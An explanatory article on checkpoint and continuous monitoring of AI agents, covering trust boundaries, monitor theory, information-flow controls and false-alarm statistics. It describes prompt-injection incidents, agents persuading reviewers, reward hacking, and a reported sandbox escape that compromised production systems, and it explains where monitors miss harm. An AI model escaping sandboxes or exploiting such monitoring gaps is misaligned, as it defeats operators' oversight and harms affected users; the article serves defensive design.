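# Checkpoint-Triggered and Continuous Monitoring of Autonomous AI Agents

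## What checkpoint and continuous monitoring are

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before taking the next step. The tools run shell commands, edit files, open web pages and send messages, so an agent's mistake can delete a database or leak a password, while a chatbot's mistake usually only produces a bad answer. Developers therefore monitor agents. A monitor is a program, a second model or a person that inspects the agent's work and can raise an alarm or stop the agent. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things to catch, and says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

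Checkpoint monitoring inspects an agent only when a listed event occurs, usually when the agent crosses a trust boundary, the line between what the operator has decided to trust and everything else. Continuous monitoring inspects the agent at every tool call or more often, regardless of what the call does.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, which Bolin calls the harness, does most of the steps:

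1. The harness builds a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and its permissions, and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which generates text in reply.
3. That text is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file.
4. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again.
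5. The loop goes on until the model produces a message and no tool call. One request from the user can set off hundreds of calls.

The model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into actions. Each pass through the loop can therefore be inspected at two natural points, before the harness runs a call and after the tool returns but before the model reads the result. Microsoft's Foundry agent service puts guardrails at both points, according to *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions runtime controls actually check.

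The growing prompt is also a record of the session, or trajectory: messages, reasoning where available, actions and results. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a Codex session nears the limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. A monitor that reads only the agent's current prompt then loses the detail, so judging whole sessions requires a separate log.

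### A bug fix, action by action

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that a stranger has reported on a public website, and to push the fix to the team's shared code. The session might run like this:

| Step | Action | Trust-boundary event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the bug report from the web | Outside content comes in |
| 2 | Read the source files that handle dates | None |
| 3 | Edit one of them | None |
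| 4 | Install a date-handling package | A new tool comes in |
| 5 | Run the tests, two of which fail | None |
| 6 | Read a settings file outside the project folder | The agent leaves its sandbox |
| 7 | Ask a second agent to write a missing test | Delegation |
| 8 | Revise the fix | None |
| 9 | Run the tests again | None |
| 10 | Commit the change and push it | Publishing |

A continuous monitor inspects this session ten times and a checkpoint monitor five.

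Step 1 matters because a stranger wrote the text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes prompt injection as instructions planted in a file, web page or tool output that redirect the agent from the user's task to an attacker's. The software company Software Mansion lists an agent incident from May 2025 that began the same way as the bug fix. A malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to leak data from private repositories through a pull request.

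An installed package runs with the agent's permissions, and the agent may have chosen an unsafe package. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security foundation, warns that coding assistants often suggest packages that do not exist, and attackers can register those names.

Step 6 crosses a different kind of boundary, the sandbox, which is an enforced limit on the files, networks and processes an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation for Codex distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical limits, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent has to stop and ask before crossing them. A request to cross can go to the user or to a reviewing model (Codex Auto-review), while actions inside the limits run without extra review. Bolin notes that the limits apply to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools a user adds from other servers have to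 enforce their own.

Delegation is easy to overlook as a crossing because no data leaves the organisation. But the second agent receives the first agent's instruction where it would normally receive the user's request, so, as Anthropic points out, any action it specifies looks fully authorised. The second agent's reply is also a crossing, because that agent may have read a planted instruction while working. At step 10, the work reaches other people. A local commit is easy to undo, but a push may start an automatic deployment within minutes.

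The operator sets all these boundaries. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, trusts only the current code repository until the user adds to the list. Crossing a boundary is not necessarily dangerous. Apollo Research, whose *Watcher* tool scores every action of a coding agent, notes that the risk of a push depends on what the agent is pushing and where.

A combination of events can matter more than any single event. Meta's *Practical AI agent security* proposes an "Agents Rule of Two". Under the rule, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate with the outside. If the settings file at step 6 holds a database password, the agent fixing the bug has all three by step 10, but someone who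 looked only at the push would not know that.

### When it fires, what it reads, whether it blocks

A designer can choose separately whether a monitor runs at checkpoints or continuously, how much memory it has, and how much power it has to stop the agent. People often talk as though the first choice determined the other two.

One difference between monitoring schemes is when they inspect the agent: on listed events, on every action, or on every token (the word fragments a model produces one at a time). Some schemes fall in between. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, describes monitors that call a language model at fixed step intervals to keep costs down. Like continuous monitors, these run regardless of what the action is, but they skip most actions.

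In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) built a system in which rules that need little compute examine each pending action and select the ones that a language model then audits. This gate makes the system a little harder to classify, because the rules run at every step but the language model doesn't. It makes most sense to base the label on the language model, which needs more compute, and call this checkpoint monitoring.

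Monitors also differ in how much they read. The narrowest read only one action at a time, which is enough to enforce some rules. *Introducing Prempti policy and visibility for AI coding agents* (2026), from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), shows a rule that blocks any shell command that feeds downloaded content straight into a command interpreter. Many sensible policies also require the history of earlier actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a policy under which an irreversible action on an object requires an earlier approval for that same object, which no monitor can check from the action alone.

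A wider view adds the user's messages, or the whole trajectory with the agent's written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, say it is now common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its reasoning, or both. A monitor can also bypass the text by using an activation readout, a small classifier that works on the agent model's internal numerical states. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports readouts that detect, in real time, when a model is gaming its task. Similar readouts form the bottom layer of the internal system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

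Findings differ on how much it matters what a monitor can see. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that saw the model's reasoning. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose and the tool results from the auto mode reviewer, partly because a persuasive agent could persuade the reviewer to approve its actions. When Anthropic included them again, results on its test of overeager actions got worse. These findings don't really conflict, because OpenAI tested across a large suite of evaluations and Anthropic on 52 real cases, and an agent's remarks to its user are not the same text as its working reasoning. But they show that a monitor doesn't always improve when it reads more.

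The remaining choice is whether the agent has to wait for the review. Under blocking review, the action does not run until the monitor has reached a verdict. With after-the-fact review, the action has already happened, so the monitor can only limit the damage or inform somebody. *Cadence* covers an intermediate option, in which the monitor works while the agent continues. This removes most of the delay, but a serious error may become unrecoverable before the review finishes. LivePlan, one of the systems it surveys, blocks severe misbehaviour and only adds a note to the trajectory for minor cases.

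"Checkpoint" and "continuous" describe only the first of these choices. Claude Code's auto mode has a checkpoint when a second agent hands its work back, and the reviewer reads that agent's full action history. Prempti's shell rule tests every command, but without considering earlier ones. So when a study reports that one design beat the other, the two monitors may also have read different things.

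### Counting catches and false alarms

Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a monitor performs. Recall is the share of harmful actions or sessions it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags.

Zhang and colleagues provide a convenient example. They replayed recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 356 workplace tasks, and in one condition had a language model audit every action. Their test set held 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones, and the rates they report correspond to these counts:

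| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 66 | 15 | 81 |
| Safe runs | 8 | 60 | 68 |

Recall is 81.5% (66/81), and the false positive rate is 11.8% (8/68). Both figures come from clear-cut cases, because the researchers kept only runs on which a rule-based checker and a model judge agreed, and left out unsafe actions that an agent attempted but did not complete.

More than half of these runs are unsafe, a far higher share than in ordinary use. If only 100 sessions in 100,000 were harmful, a monitor with the same two rates would catch about 81 of them and raise some 11,750 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 145 would be real. A false positive rate that looks tolerable on a balanced benchmark can therefore produce more false alarms than a team of human reviewers can handle.

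Error rates per action and per session are not comparable, and published figures use both. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions will flag at least one action in 63% of harmless hundred-action sessions, if its errors are independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Designers reduce false alarms per session by combining verdicts. Zhang and colleagues, for example, flag a run after one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious".

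### The case for each design

The argument for checkpoints is that review is most useful just before an action can cause harm. A bad edit at step 3 of the bug fix hurts nobody while it stays in the sandbox, and the developer can undo it. If the sandbox holds, an agent can do damage outside it only through a listed event, so the operator can review those events thoroughly, with a strong model, the full history, and a few minutes of a person's attention. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated chain of security agents that receives a phishing email with planted instructions. Most of the chain's work is routine. The clearest sign of trouble comes when one agent tries to add the sender to an allow-list. The auditor traces that edit back to the planted text and blocks it before any mail goes out.

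This depends on the sandbox holding, and sometimes it does not. Zhang and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also depends on which actions are on the list. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark test, the every-action audit flagged ten unsafe runs that the gated audit missed. In five of those, the gate had skipped the action that showed the run was unsafe, such as a dependency upgrade or a click in a browser.

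The main advantage of continuous review is that nobody has to guess in advance what harm will look like. Anthropic says of its own list of risky permission rules that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". A monitor that inspects everything can also catch a problem at step 3 that would be hard to spot at step 10, when the same edit is part of a large change.

Continuous monitoring can require a lot of reading. If each of *n* actions adds *t* tokens to the trajectory, a monitor that rereads the whole trajectory after every action processes *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. For 200 actions, that is about a hundred times the length of the session. Reusing earlier computation makes this much less expensive, but operators may still be tempted to save money by using a weaker model or a shorter memory, which would make the monitor worse at interpreting the actions it inspects.

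Operators can do both. Computer Weekly reports that the agent framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends both checkpoints for human approval and continuous monitoring, although "continuous" there means throughout the agent's lifecycle, a looser standard than inspecting every action. When the budget is limited, the choice between them depends on how much of the harm passes through a listed event and how often a reviewer at that event would recognise it.

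### What each kind of evidence can settle

Researchers can prove that a monitor that sees only certain information, or can intervene only in certain ways, cannot enforce certain policies, however sophisticated it is. These proofs don't show how often real agents break those policies.

Replay experiments run several monitors over the same recorded trajectories, which is the cleanest way to compare their recall and false positives. But because the recorded behaviour is fixed, a replay cannot show what an agent would have done after being blocked. Measurements of time and compute are reliable for the system tested, but they quickly become outdated as prices and caching change.

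Records from deployed products show how many actions reach a reviewer in ordinary work and how often the reviewer objects. They are much less useful for measuring recall, because nobody has a full count of the harmful actions that went undetected. Studies of human approvers test whether the person at the checkpoint reads the request, which checkpoint designs often assume. The results may not apply to people with other skills, or to someone facing the hundredth prompt of the day.

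Coverage is the share of actions that a control checks. A control can't catch an action it never checks, and it can still misjudge one it does. Attack tests plant known harmful behaviour to see whether the control flags it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, examined how OpenAI and Anthropic assess their after-the-fact review and concluded that outsiders cannot judge its overall effectiveness from what the companies publish. Anthropic, for instance, reports how often monitors flag constructed attacks, but not how many of those pass later filters and reach a person. GovAI wants companies to report coverage and the time from attack to detection separately, and cautions that catch rates on constructed attacks are informative only if real attacks would look similar.

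Incident reports show that a failure can happen, and the good ones show which inspection would have caught it. They cannot be used to estimate how often the failure happens, because people rarely write up sessions in which nothing went wrong.

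## What theory says a monitor can enforce

Decades before AI agents existed, computer security researchers studied what a monitor can enforce. They considered a program that has legitimate access to a machine but is not fully trusted, and a separate mechanism that inspects what the program does. Many of their results also apply to AI agents, because the results depend only on what the monitor can observe and what it can stop.

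### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence was to keep outsiders away from the machine, which does nothing about a malicious user who is allowed to log in and write programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It had to meet three requirements:

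1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It always runs.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell system of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the supervisor program that handled input and output mostly ran with that check switched off. Counting the supervisor as part of the monitor didn't help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big to verify. The Air Force couldn't rely on hired testers either, because if they failed to break in, Anderson wrote, the most anyone could conclude was that the system's security was unknown.

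Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), call the second requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system must check every access to every object. They offer their design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves careful review.

A language model that reviews an agent's actions meets these requirements only in part. Every tool call passes through the harness, so the harness can make sure that the reviewer always runs. But one call can start a script that opens a thousand files, and the harness intercepts only the call. Checking each file access requires a sandbox enforced by the operating system. A checkpoint design also has the reviewer skip most actions, so the gate that selects which actions to review becomes part of the mechanism and has to meet the same requirements.

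Tampering is harder to rule out. An operator can keep the reviewer's code and weights out of the agent's reach, but the reviewer still reads text that the agent or a stranger wrote, and that text can sway its verdict. A reviewer with billions of parameters can't meet the size requirement, because nobody can test it exhaustively.

The sandbox and the harness code that carries out verdicts are therefore the only parts of an agent system that could qualify as a reference monitor. The reviewing model is better treated as advisory. The agent's tools also affect how feasible it is to secure the system. Anderson thought that, on the machines of his time, it was feasible to secure a system that offered only database queries, but not one that let users program freely. An agent with a shell can program freely, so it falls into the second category.

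### What a monitor can enforce by halting the agent

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program step by step and can do nothing except halt it. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are policies of the form "this bad thing never happens". A safety property meets three conditions:

- People can judge each run on its own, without comparing it to other runs the program might have had.
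- Once a partial run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Let σ be a run, σ[..i] its first *i* steps, and Γ the set of acceptable runs. Γ is a safety property if, for every σ outside Γ, there is some *i* such that σ[..i] followed by any continuation τ is also outside Γ. A monitor can observe only the steps taken so far, so it cannot let a bad partial run continue on the chance that a later step will make it acceptable, because the program might stop before that step.

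"The agent never pushes to the main branch" is a safety property, but "the agent eventually tests its fix" is not, because however long the agent has gone without testing, it could still do so later, and halting it would guarantee that it never does. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

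A monitor that can only halt the agent cannot make it test its fix. Operators can often get around this limit by turning the duty into a condition on a later action. For example, the monitor can block the agent from pushing the fix until the tests have passed. This is part of why checkpoints are a natural way to write policies.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. It can enforce a limit of ten actions by halting the agent, but not a limit of ten minutes, because it cannot stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) extended Schneider's analysis by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, an agent's harness can refuse a tool call, but it cannot stop a stranger from editing a bug report.

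### One bit of memory

Schneider describes enforceable policies as security automata. An automaton has a set of states and a rule for moving between them, and the monitor halts the program when the rule provides no move. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. Adapted to agents, the policy becomes "send nothing out after reading a secret", and it takes two states:

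| Current state | Agent reads a secret | Agent sends something out | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | Allow, go to "secret read" | Allow, stay | Allow, stay |
| Secret read | Allow, stay | Halt | Allow, stay |

Suppose again that the settings file at step 6 of the bug fix holds a database password. The agent sends out requests when it fetches the bug report at step 1 and the package at step 4, but the state is still clean, so the monitor allows both. Step 6 changes the state. The monitor allows steps 7 to 9 as long as the second agent and the tests stay inside the sandbox. The push at step 10 is a send, so the monitor halts the agent.

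Unlike the automaton, a check that examines only the push can't distinguish a session that includes step 6 from one that ends in the same push without it. The check receives the same input in both sessions and must return the same verdict, so it is wrong in one of them. Running it at all ten steps doesn't help if each verdict still depends on a single action. Without memory, a monitor can prevent the violation only by forbidding every secret read or every send, and either rule would also block a great deal of harmless work.

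The monitor can enforce this policy by setting one bit at step 6 and checking it at step 10. Inspecting more often does not make up for a lack of memory.

A checkpoint monitor can get that bit in two ways. The operator can add secret reads to the list of events that trigger the monitor, so that it runs at step 6 and updates its state. Or the harness can log every action, and the reviewer at step 10 can search the log. The log has to be stored where the agent can't alter it. Either way, the read must be recorded when it happens but can be judged later.

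Schneider also gives an exact rule for which steps a monitor can skip: those that would leave the automaton in the same state. In the bug fix, that leaves only steps 6 and 10 to check. Computers already protect memory this way, with hardware that interrupts a program only on the references that matter. So if a policy can be written as an automaton, a checkpoint monitor with the right list of checkpoints enforces exactly what a continuous monitor with the same memory would.

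But the list has to be right. Schneider points out that anyone who corrupts the filter defeats the monitor. A program may also have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the policy's author has to find them all. For a coding agent, these include installing packages, running tests that contact a server, and making requests to a second agent that has network access.

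### How much to remember

Many kinds of memory lie between one bit and the full trajectory. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) ranks monitors by what they record, from no history to the complete sequence of events, and proves that a monitor with strictly more information can enforce strictly more policies.

Fong was most interested in monitors that record which events have occurred but not their order. Such a monitor can enforce the rule about secrets. It can also enforce a scheme that classifies running programs as, for example, browsers, editors or shells by what they have done so far. Under this scheme, a program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files. The same kind of monitor can enforce Meta's Rule of Two, since it only has to record which of the risky properties the session already has.

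This kind of memory fails when order matters. For example, the policy "push only if the tests have run since the last edit" allows edit, test, push but forbids test, edit, push. The monitor has the same two events in memory at the push in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Fong proves the general result with a similar pair of sequences. In this case, the monitor can enforce the policy if it deletes "test" from its memory whenever the agent edits a file. Fong shows that selective forgetting lets these monitors enforce additional policies, although there are still enforceable policies that none of them can enforce.

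Java and some similar systems decide what code may do by looking at which procedures are currently running. Fong also showed that a monitor of this kind can't enforce "no B once A has happened", because A may already have finished. The same problem arises when an agent delegates work. If a second agent reads the password, hands back its work and shuts down, a monitor that considers only the agents now running has no record that the password was read.

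Fong's ranking is compatible with Anthropic's finding that its reviewer did worse when it read more. The ranking concerns what a correct rule could do with the information, but a language model can misjudge what it reads.

### Holding actions back

Real monitors can do more than halt a program. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can also suppress actions, insert them, or do both, and called the last kind edit automata. The benefit of these extra powers depends on whether the program can wait.

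Even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties if it must let each action of an acceptable run through before processing the next, and the program could attempt any sequence of actions. If the monitor may hold actions and release them later, it can enforce any property of runs that eventually end, by withholding actions until the run so far satisfies the policy and then releasing them all at once. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. The monitor holds back the taking until the customer pays, then releases both actions together.

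Agents mostly need their actions to go through one at a time, because each result determines the next step. If the monitor holds back a web search, the agent has nothing to read. But some actions can wait. An email can sit in an outbox, and edits can go into a private copy of the code. The bug fix already works this way. The agent gets real results from its own copy, and a reviewer at step 10 can still reject the whole change.

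Holding actions back doesn't help with steps 1 and 4, where the requests leave immediately. Inserting actions is also useful. If the agent tries to push without testing, the harness can run the tests itself and let the push continue if they pass.

### When the approved thing changes

The theory so far assumes that the harness carries out exactly what the monitor approved. Suppose a reviewer reads the fix after step 9 and approves the push, but the second agent commits another change to the same branch before the push runs. The command "push the current branch" is the same, but it now publishes code that nobody reviewed. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about a version of it when they advised designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

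*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) measures the problem in agents with a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks. It tests rewriting prompts, monitoring the relevant state for changes, and combining the check and the use into a single tool. Together, these reduced the vulnerabilities in executed trajectories from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes later work that found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

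For content that the operator controls, a stricter fix is to tie the approval to the exact thing that the reviewer saw:

1. The harness saves a copy of everything the verdict covers, including the files, the full command and the destination.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of that copy, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the content changes.
3. Just before running the action, it computes the hash again and discards the approval if the two differ.
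4. It runs the action on the saved copy, so that nobody can swap the original at the last moment.

Git, the system most programmers use to track code, makes this fairly easy because it identifies each commit by a hash. The reviewer can approve pushing a specific commit to a specific branch, and a later commit needs a new approval. For a package, the approval can name the version and the hash of its contents.

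A hash cannot prevent a third party's web page or a bank balance from changing. In these cases, the harness can check again right before acting, or use a service that accepts an update only if the record hasn't changed since the agent read it. Continuous monitoring has the same weakness, because another process can alter a file after an action is inspected but before it runs. The gap is longest when the reviewer is a person, who may take an hour to answer.

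### Labels that travel with the data

The two-state automaton blocks the push at step 10 even if the fix contains nothing from the settings file. According to Schneider, some overblocking is unavoidable. Whether information flowed from the password to the push depends partly on what the push would have contained if the password had been different, and a monitor observes only the actual run. It therefore can't enforce "no secret leaks" exactly and has to enforce a stricter rule.

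Labels on the data allow a closer approximation. An early example is ADEPT, a system described by Saltzer and Schroeder that labelled all output with the highest classification it had encountered while running. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which applies the idea to agents. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that FIDES attaches a confidentiality label and an integrity label to every piece of data, and that fixed rules determine which labels a tool call may involve.

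Once the agent's model has read a secret, a cautious system must assume that anything the model writes afterwards could depend on it. FIDES can therefore store a tool's output in a variable. The agent can't base decisions on that output without further secure processing.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend it, describes the process:

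1. A privileged model receives the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted content.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against the policy.

The separation prevents planted instructions from changing which actions the agent takes. The labels handle the subtler case where planted text changes the data inside a legitimate action, such as the address on an email. In the bug fix, the password's label would list the developer as its only permitted reader. The check at step 10 fails if the pushed code derives from the password; otherwise, this policy allows the push. The checkpoint doesn't need to review step 6, because the label already records the relevant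 history.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion only modestly on AgentDojo, the benchmark researchers have used most, which simulates office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections there with "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) still reports some loss of usefulness, but predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

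That loss is probably largest on tasks where the next step depends on untrusted content, which the FIDES evaluation examines separately. Fixing a reported bug is one such task, because planning the fix requires knowing what a stranger reported. Comparable performance on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of comparable performance in debugging.

The guarantees also depend on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python has features, such as errors that redirect the program, that make plans hard to analyse in advance and rule out strong guarantees about where information flows. This objection is close to Anderson's third requirement, that people must be able to verify the mechanism completely.

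### Policies nobody can write down

All of these results assume that someone can state the policy as a condition on actions. Nobody has an automaton for "harm" or for "what the user meant". Suppose the fix to the date code passes every test but will charge customers the wrong amount in the next leap year. The trajectory contains the faulty line, but no rule written in advance identifies it. Or suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, and some of them belong to a colleague. The trajectory doesn't show whether the user meant to include those. Ligatti and colleagues note that their automata can fail when a policy depends on facts hidden from the monitor.

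Operators use a reviewing model in place of the missing rule. The theorems then apply to whatever rule the model follows in practice, including its mistakes. The theorems can still rule out some designs. For example, a reviewer that receives only the push command cannot enforce the policy on secrets, however capable it is. But a design that the theorems allow may still work badly. A monitor that halts every agent before its first action enforces every safety property, but it also prevents all useful work. The automata also treat each action as either allowed or forbidden, so they leave out weak evidence that accumulates over a session.

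If several of Schneider's monitors run side by side, and an action proceeds only when all of them allow it, the system enforces all of their policies at once. An operator can therefore add a fallible model to a set of fixed rules without weakening the rules, provided the model can only refuse. Codex's Auto-review, however, can also grant a request to leave the sandbox. When a reviewer has that power, each wrong approval lets the agent act outside the sandbox when it should not, and the reviewer becomes part of the mechanism that Anderson said people must be able to verify.

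## What theory says about limited budgets and delay

Unlike Schneider's automata, which check every step without overhead or error, a reviewing model uses tokens and time at each check and is sometimes wrong. An operator with a limited budget therefore has to decide which actions to review and whether the agent should wait for the verdict.

### A few thorough audits or many quick ones

Suppose a session has *N* actions and a gate passes a fraction *q* of them to a reviewer. The gate passes a harmful action with probability *g*, and the reviewer then recognises it with probability *r*. The monitor's recall is therefore *g* × *r*, and the reviewer audits about *qN* actions. This ignores the resources needed to run the gate, which is reasonable if the gate is a handful of rules but not if it is a language model.

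Here is a made-up example in which two monitors each have 100,000 tokens to spend on a session of 200 actions:

| | Gated monitor | Every-action monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 20 | 200 |
| Tokens per audit | 5,000 | 500 |
| Gate recall | 0.9 | No gate |
| Reviewer recall | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Overall recall | 76.5% | 60% |

The gated monitor does better because the longer audits add more recall than the gate loses. The ranking flips when *g* × *r* falls below the quick reviewer's recall. Here, that happens if the gate's recall drops below about 0.71 (0.6/0.85), or if the quick reviewer's recall rises above 0.765, perhaps because the harm is obvious from the command alone. Gating therefore works best when harm occurs in predictable places but is hard to recognise without context.

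The every-action monitor has an advantage when harm takes several actions. If a session contains three harmful actions and the quick reviewer's errors are independent, it catches at least one of them 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). The gated monitor can also catch any of the three, but a rule that misses one package upgrade will probably miss all three. If the gate always misses them together, overall recall can't exceed 0.9, however good the reviewer is. Assuming independent errors is optimistic for the quick reviewer too. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on when agents can safely reuse stored reasoning, cites evidence that language models' errors are correlated.

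Zhang and colleagues' system shows both ways to lose recall. Its tuned gate cut audits by about 71%, so *q* was roughly 0.29. Skipped actions explain only five of the ten extra misses described earlier. In the other five, the reviewer audited the relevant actions but gave milder verdicts or too few "suspicious" ones to flag the run. A gate that removes most of the actions also removes some of the evidence that the system would have added up. The reviewer's recall therefore depends on the gate, so an operator can't measure it once and multiply it by any gate's recall.

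### How false alarms add up

*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) gives a more general version of the earlier calculation of false alarms per session. If check *t* raises a false alarm with probability α*ₜ*, given that no earlier check has raised one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − Π(1 − α*ₜ*).

Suppose both reviewers in the example wrongly flag 0.4% of the harmless actions they audit, and their errors are independent. The every-action monitor then flags 55% of harmless sessions (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰), and the gated monitor flags 8% (1 − 0.996²⁰). To match that 8%, the every-action monitor's quick reviewer would need a false positive rate of 0.04% per audit, despite reading a tenth as much text each time. The operator could raise its alarm threshold, but its recall would then fall below 60%. The equal-budget comparison therefore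 overstated how well the every-action monitor performs.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. A reviewer that wrongly flags a particular test script will flag it every time the agent runs it, so the alarms are concentrated in the sessions that use that script and affect a smaller share of sessions than they would if they occurred independently.

False alarms can also inflate a monitor's measured recall. In a session with one harmful action, the every-action monitor has 199 other chances to flag something by mistake. If a researcher counts any flag in a harmful session as a catch, the every-action monitor scores 82% and the gated monitor 78%, which reverses their ranking. The researcher can avoid this by counting a catch only when the monitor flags the harmful action itself.

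### When harm is rare

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If a fraction π of sessions are harmful, and the monitor has recall *R* and session-level false positive rate *F*, then

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

Suppose again that one session in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 sessions, the gated monitor catches about 77 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 7,700 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in 100 is real. The every-action monitor catches 60 and wrongly flags about 55,000, so roughly one alarm in 920 is real.

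For half of the gated monitor's alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about 0.08% of harmless sessions, or about one false alarm per 26,000 audits. Typical benchmarks are too small to confirm a rate that low. Zhang and colleagues' test set had 68 safe runs, and even a monitor that flagged none of them could plausibly have a false positive rate of 4%.

A second, more careful reviewer helps a lot, and some products already use two-stage classifiers. If the reviewer upholds 90% of the gated monitor's real alarms and 1% of its false ones, about 69 real alarms and 77 false ones remain, and the reviewer has to check 8% of sessions. With the every-action monitor, it would have to check more than half of all sessions, and about one upheld alarm in 11 would be real. This only works if the reviewer and the monitor make different mistakes. A second copy of the same model, given the same text,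 may well uphold the first copy's false alarms.

### Evidence that builds up over a session

The harm discussed so far comes from single actions that a reviewer could recognise. Harm can also build up over many actions that each look normal. For example, an agent might read slightly more customer data than its task needs at every step.

Factories had a similar problem with machines that slowly drift out of adjustment. The standard tool was the Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm only if the current measurement falls outside set limits. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead, a method called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule:

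*S*₀ = 0

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + ℓ*ₜ*)

Raise an alarm when *Sₜ* ≥ *h*.

Here ℓ*ₜ* is the log-likelihood ratio of step *t*, the logarithm of the ratio of the observation's probability if something has gone wrong to its probability if everything is normal. It is negative on average for normal steps, so the total keeps falling back to zero. Without the floor at zero, a long harmless stretch would push the total far below zero, and later harmful steps would first have to make up that deficit.

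Suppose each harmful step contributes evidence of 0.5, which means it is about 1.65 times as likely in a session that has gone wrong as in a normal one. One such step is too little evidence for an alarm, but the total grows by 0.5 with each step and reaches the threshold of *h* = 4 at the eighth. Together, the eight steps are about 55 times as likely in a session that has gone wrong (*e*⁴ ≈ 55). A monitor without memory that needs evidence of 4 from a single step would never raise an alarm.

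Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a noisy signal whose average rises by a tenth of its standard deviation after 500 samples. The change is invisible on a plot, but CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects it 60 samples later. A threshold of 1 would have shortened that delay, but it would also have raised a false alarm at sample 112, before the change.

Raising the threshold *h* makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The delay grows much more slowly than the time between false alarms: it is roughly *h* divided by the average evidence per step, while the average time between false alarms grows at least as fast as *eʰ*. With *h* = 4, the guarantee is at most one false alarm per 55 harmless steps on average, which is too weak to be useful in a 200-action session. Guaranteeing at most one per 50,000 steps requires *h* ≈ 10.8, and the alarm then comes after about 22 harmful steps. That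 guarantee is about 900 times stronger, while the delay is less than three times as long. No other method can do much better when false alarms are rare, because CUSUM's worst-case delay then approaches the theoretical minimum.

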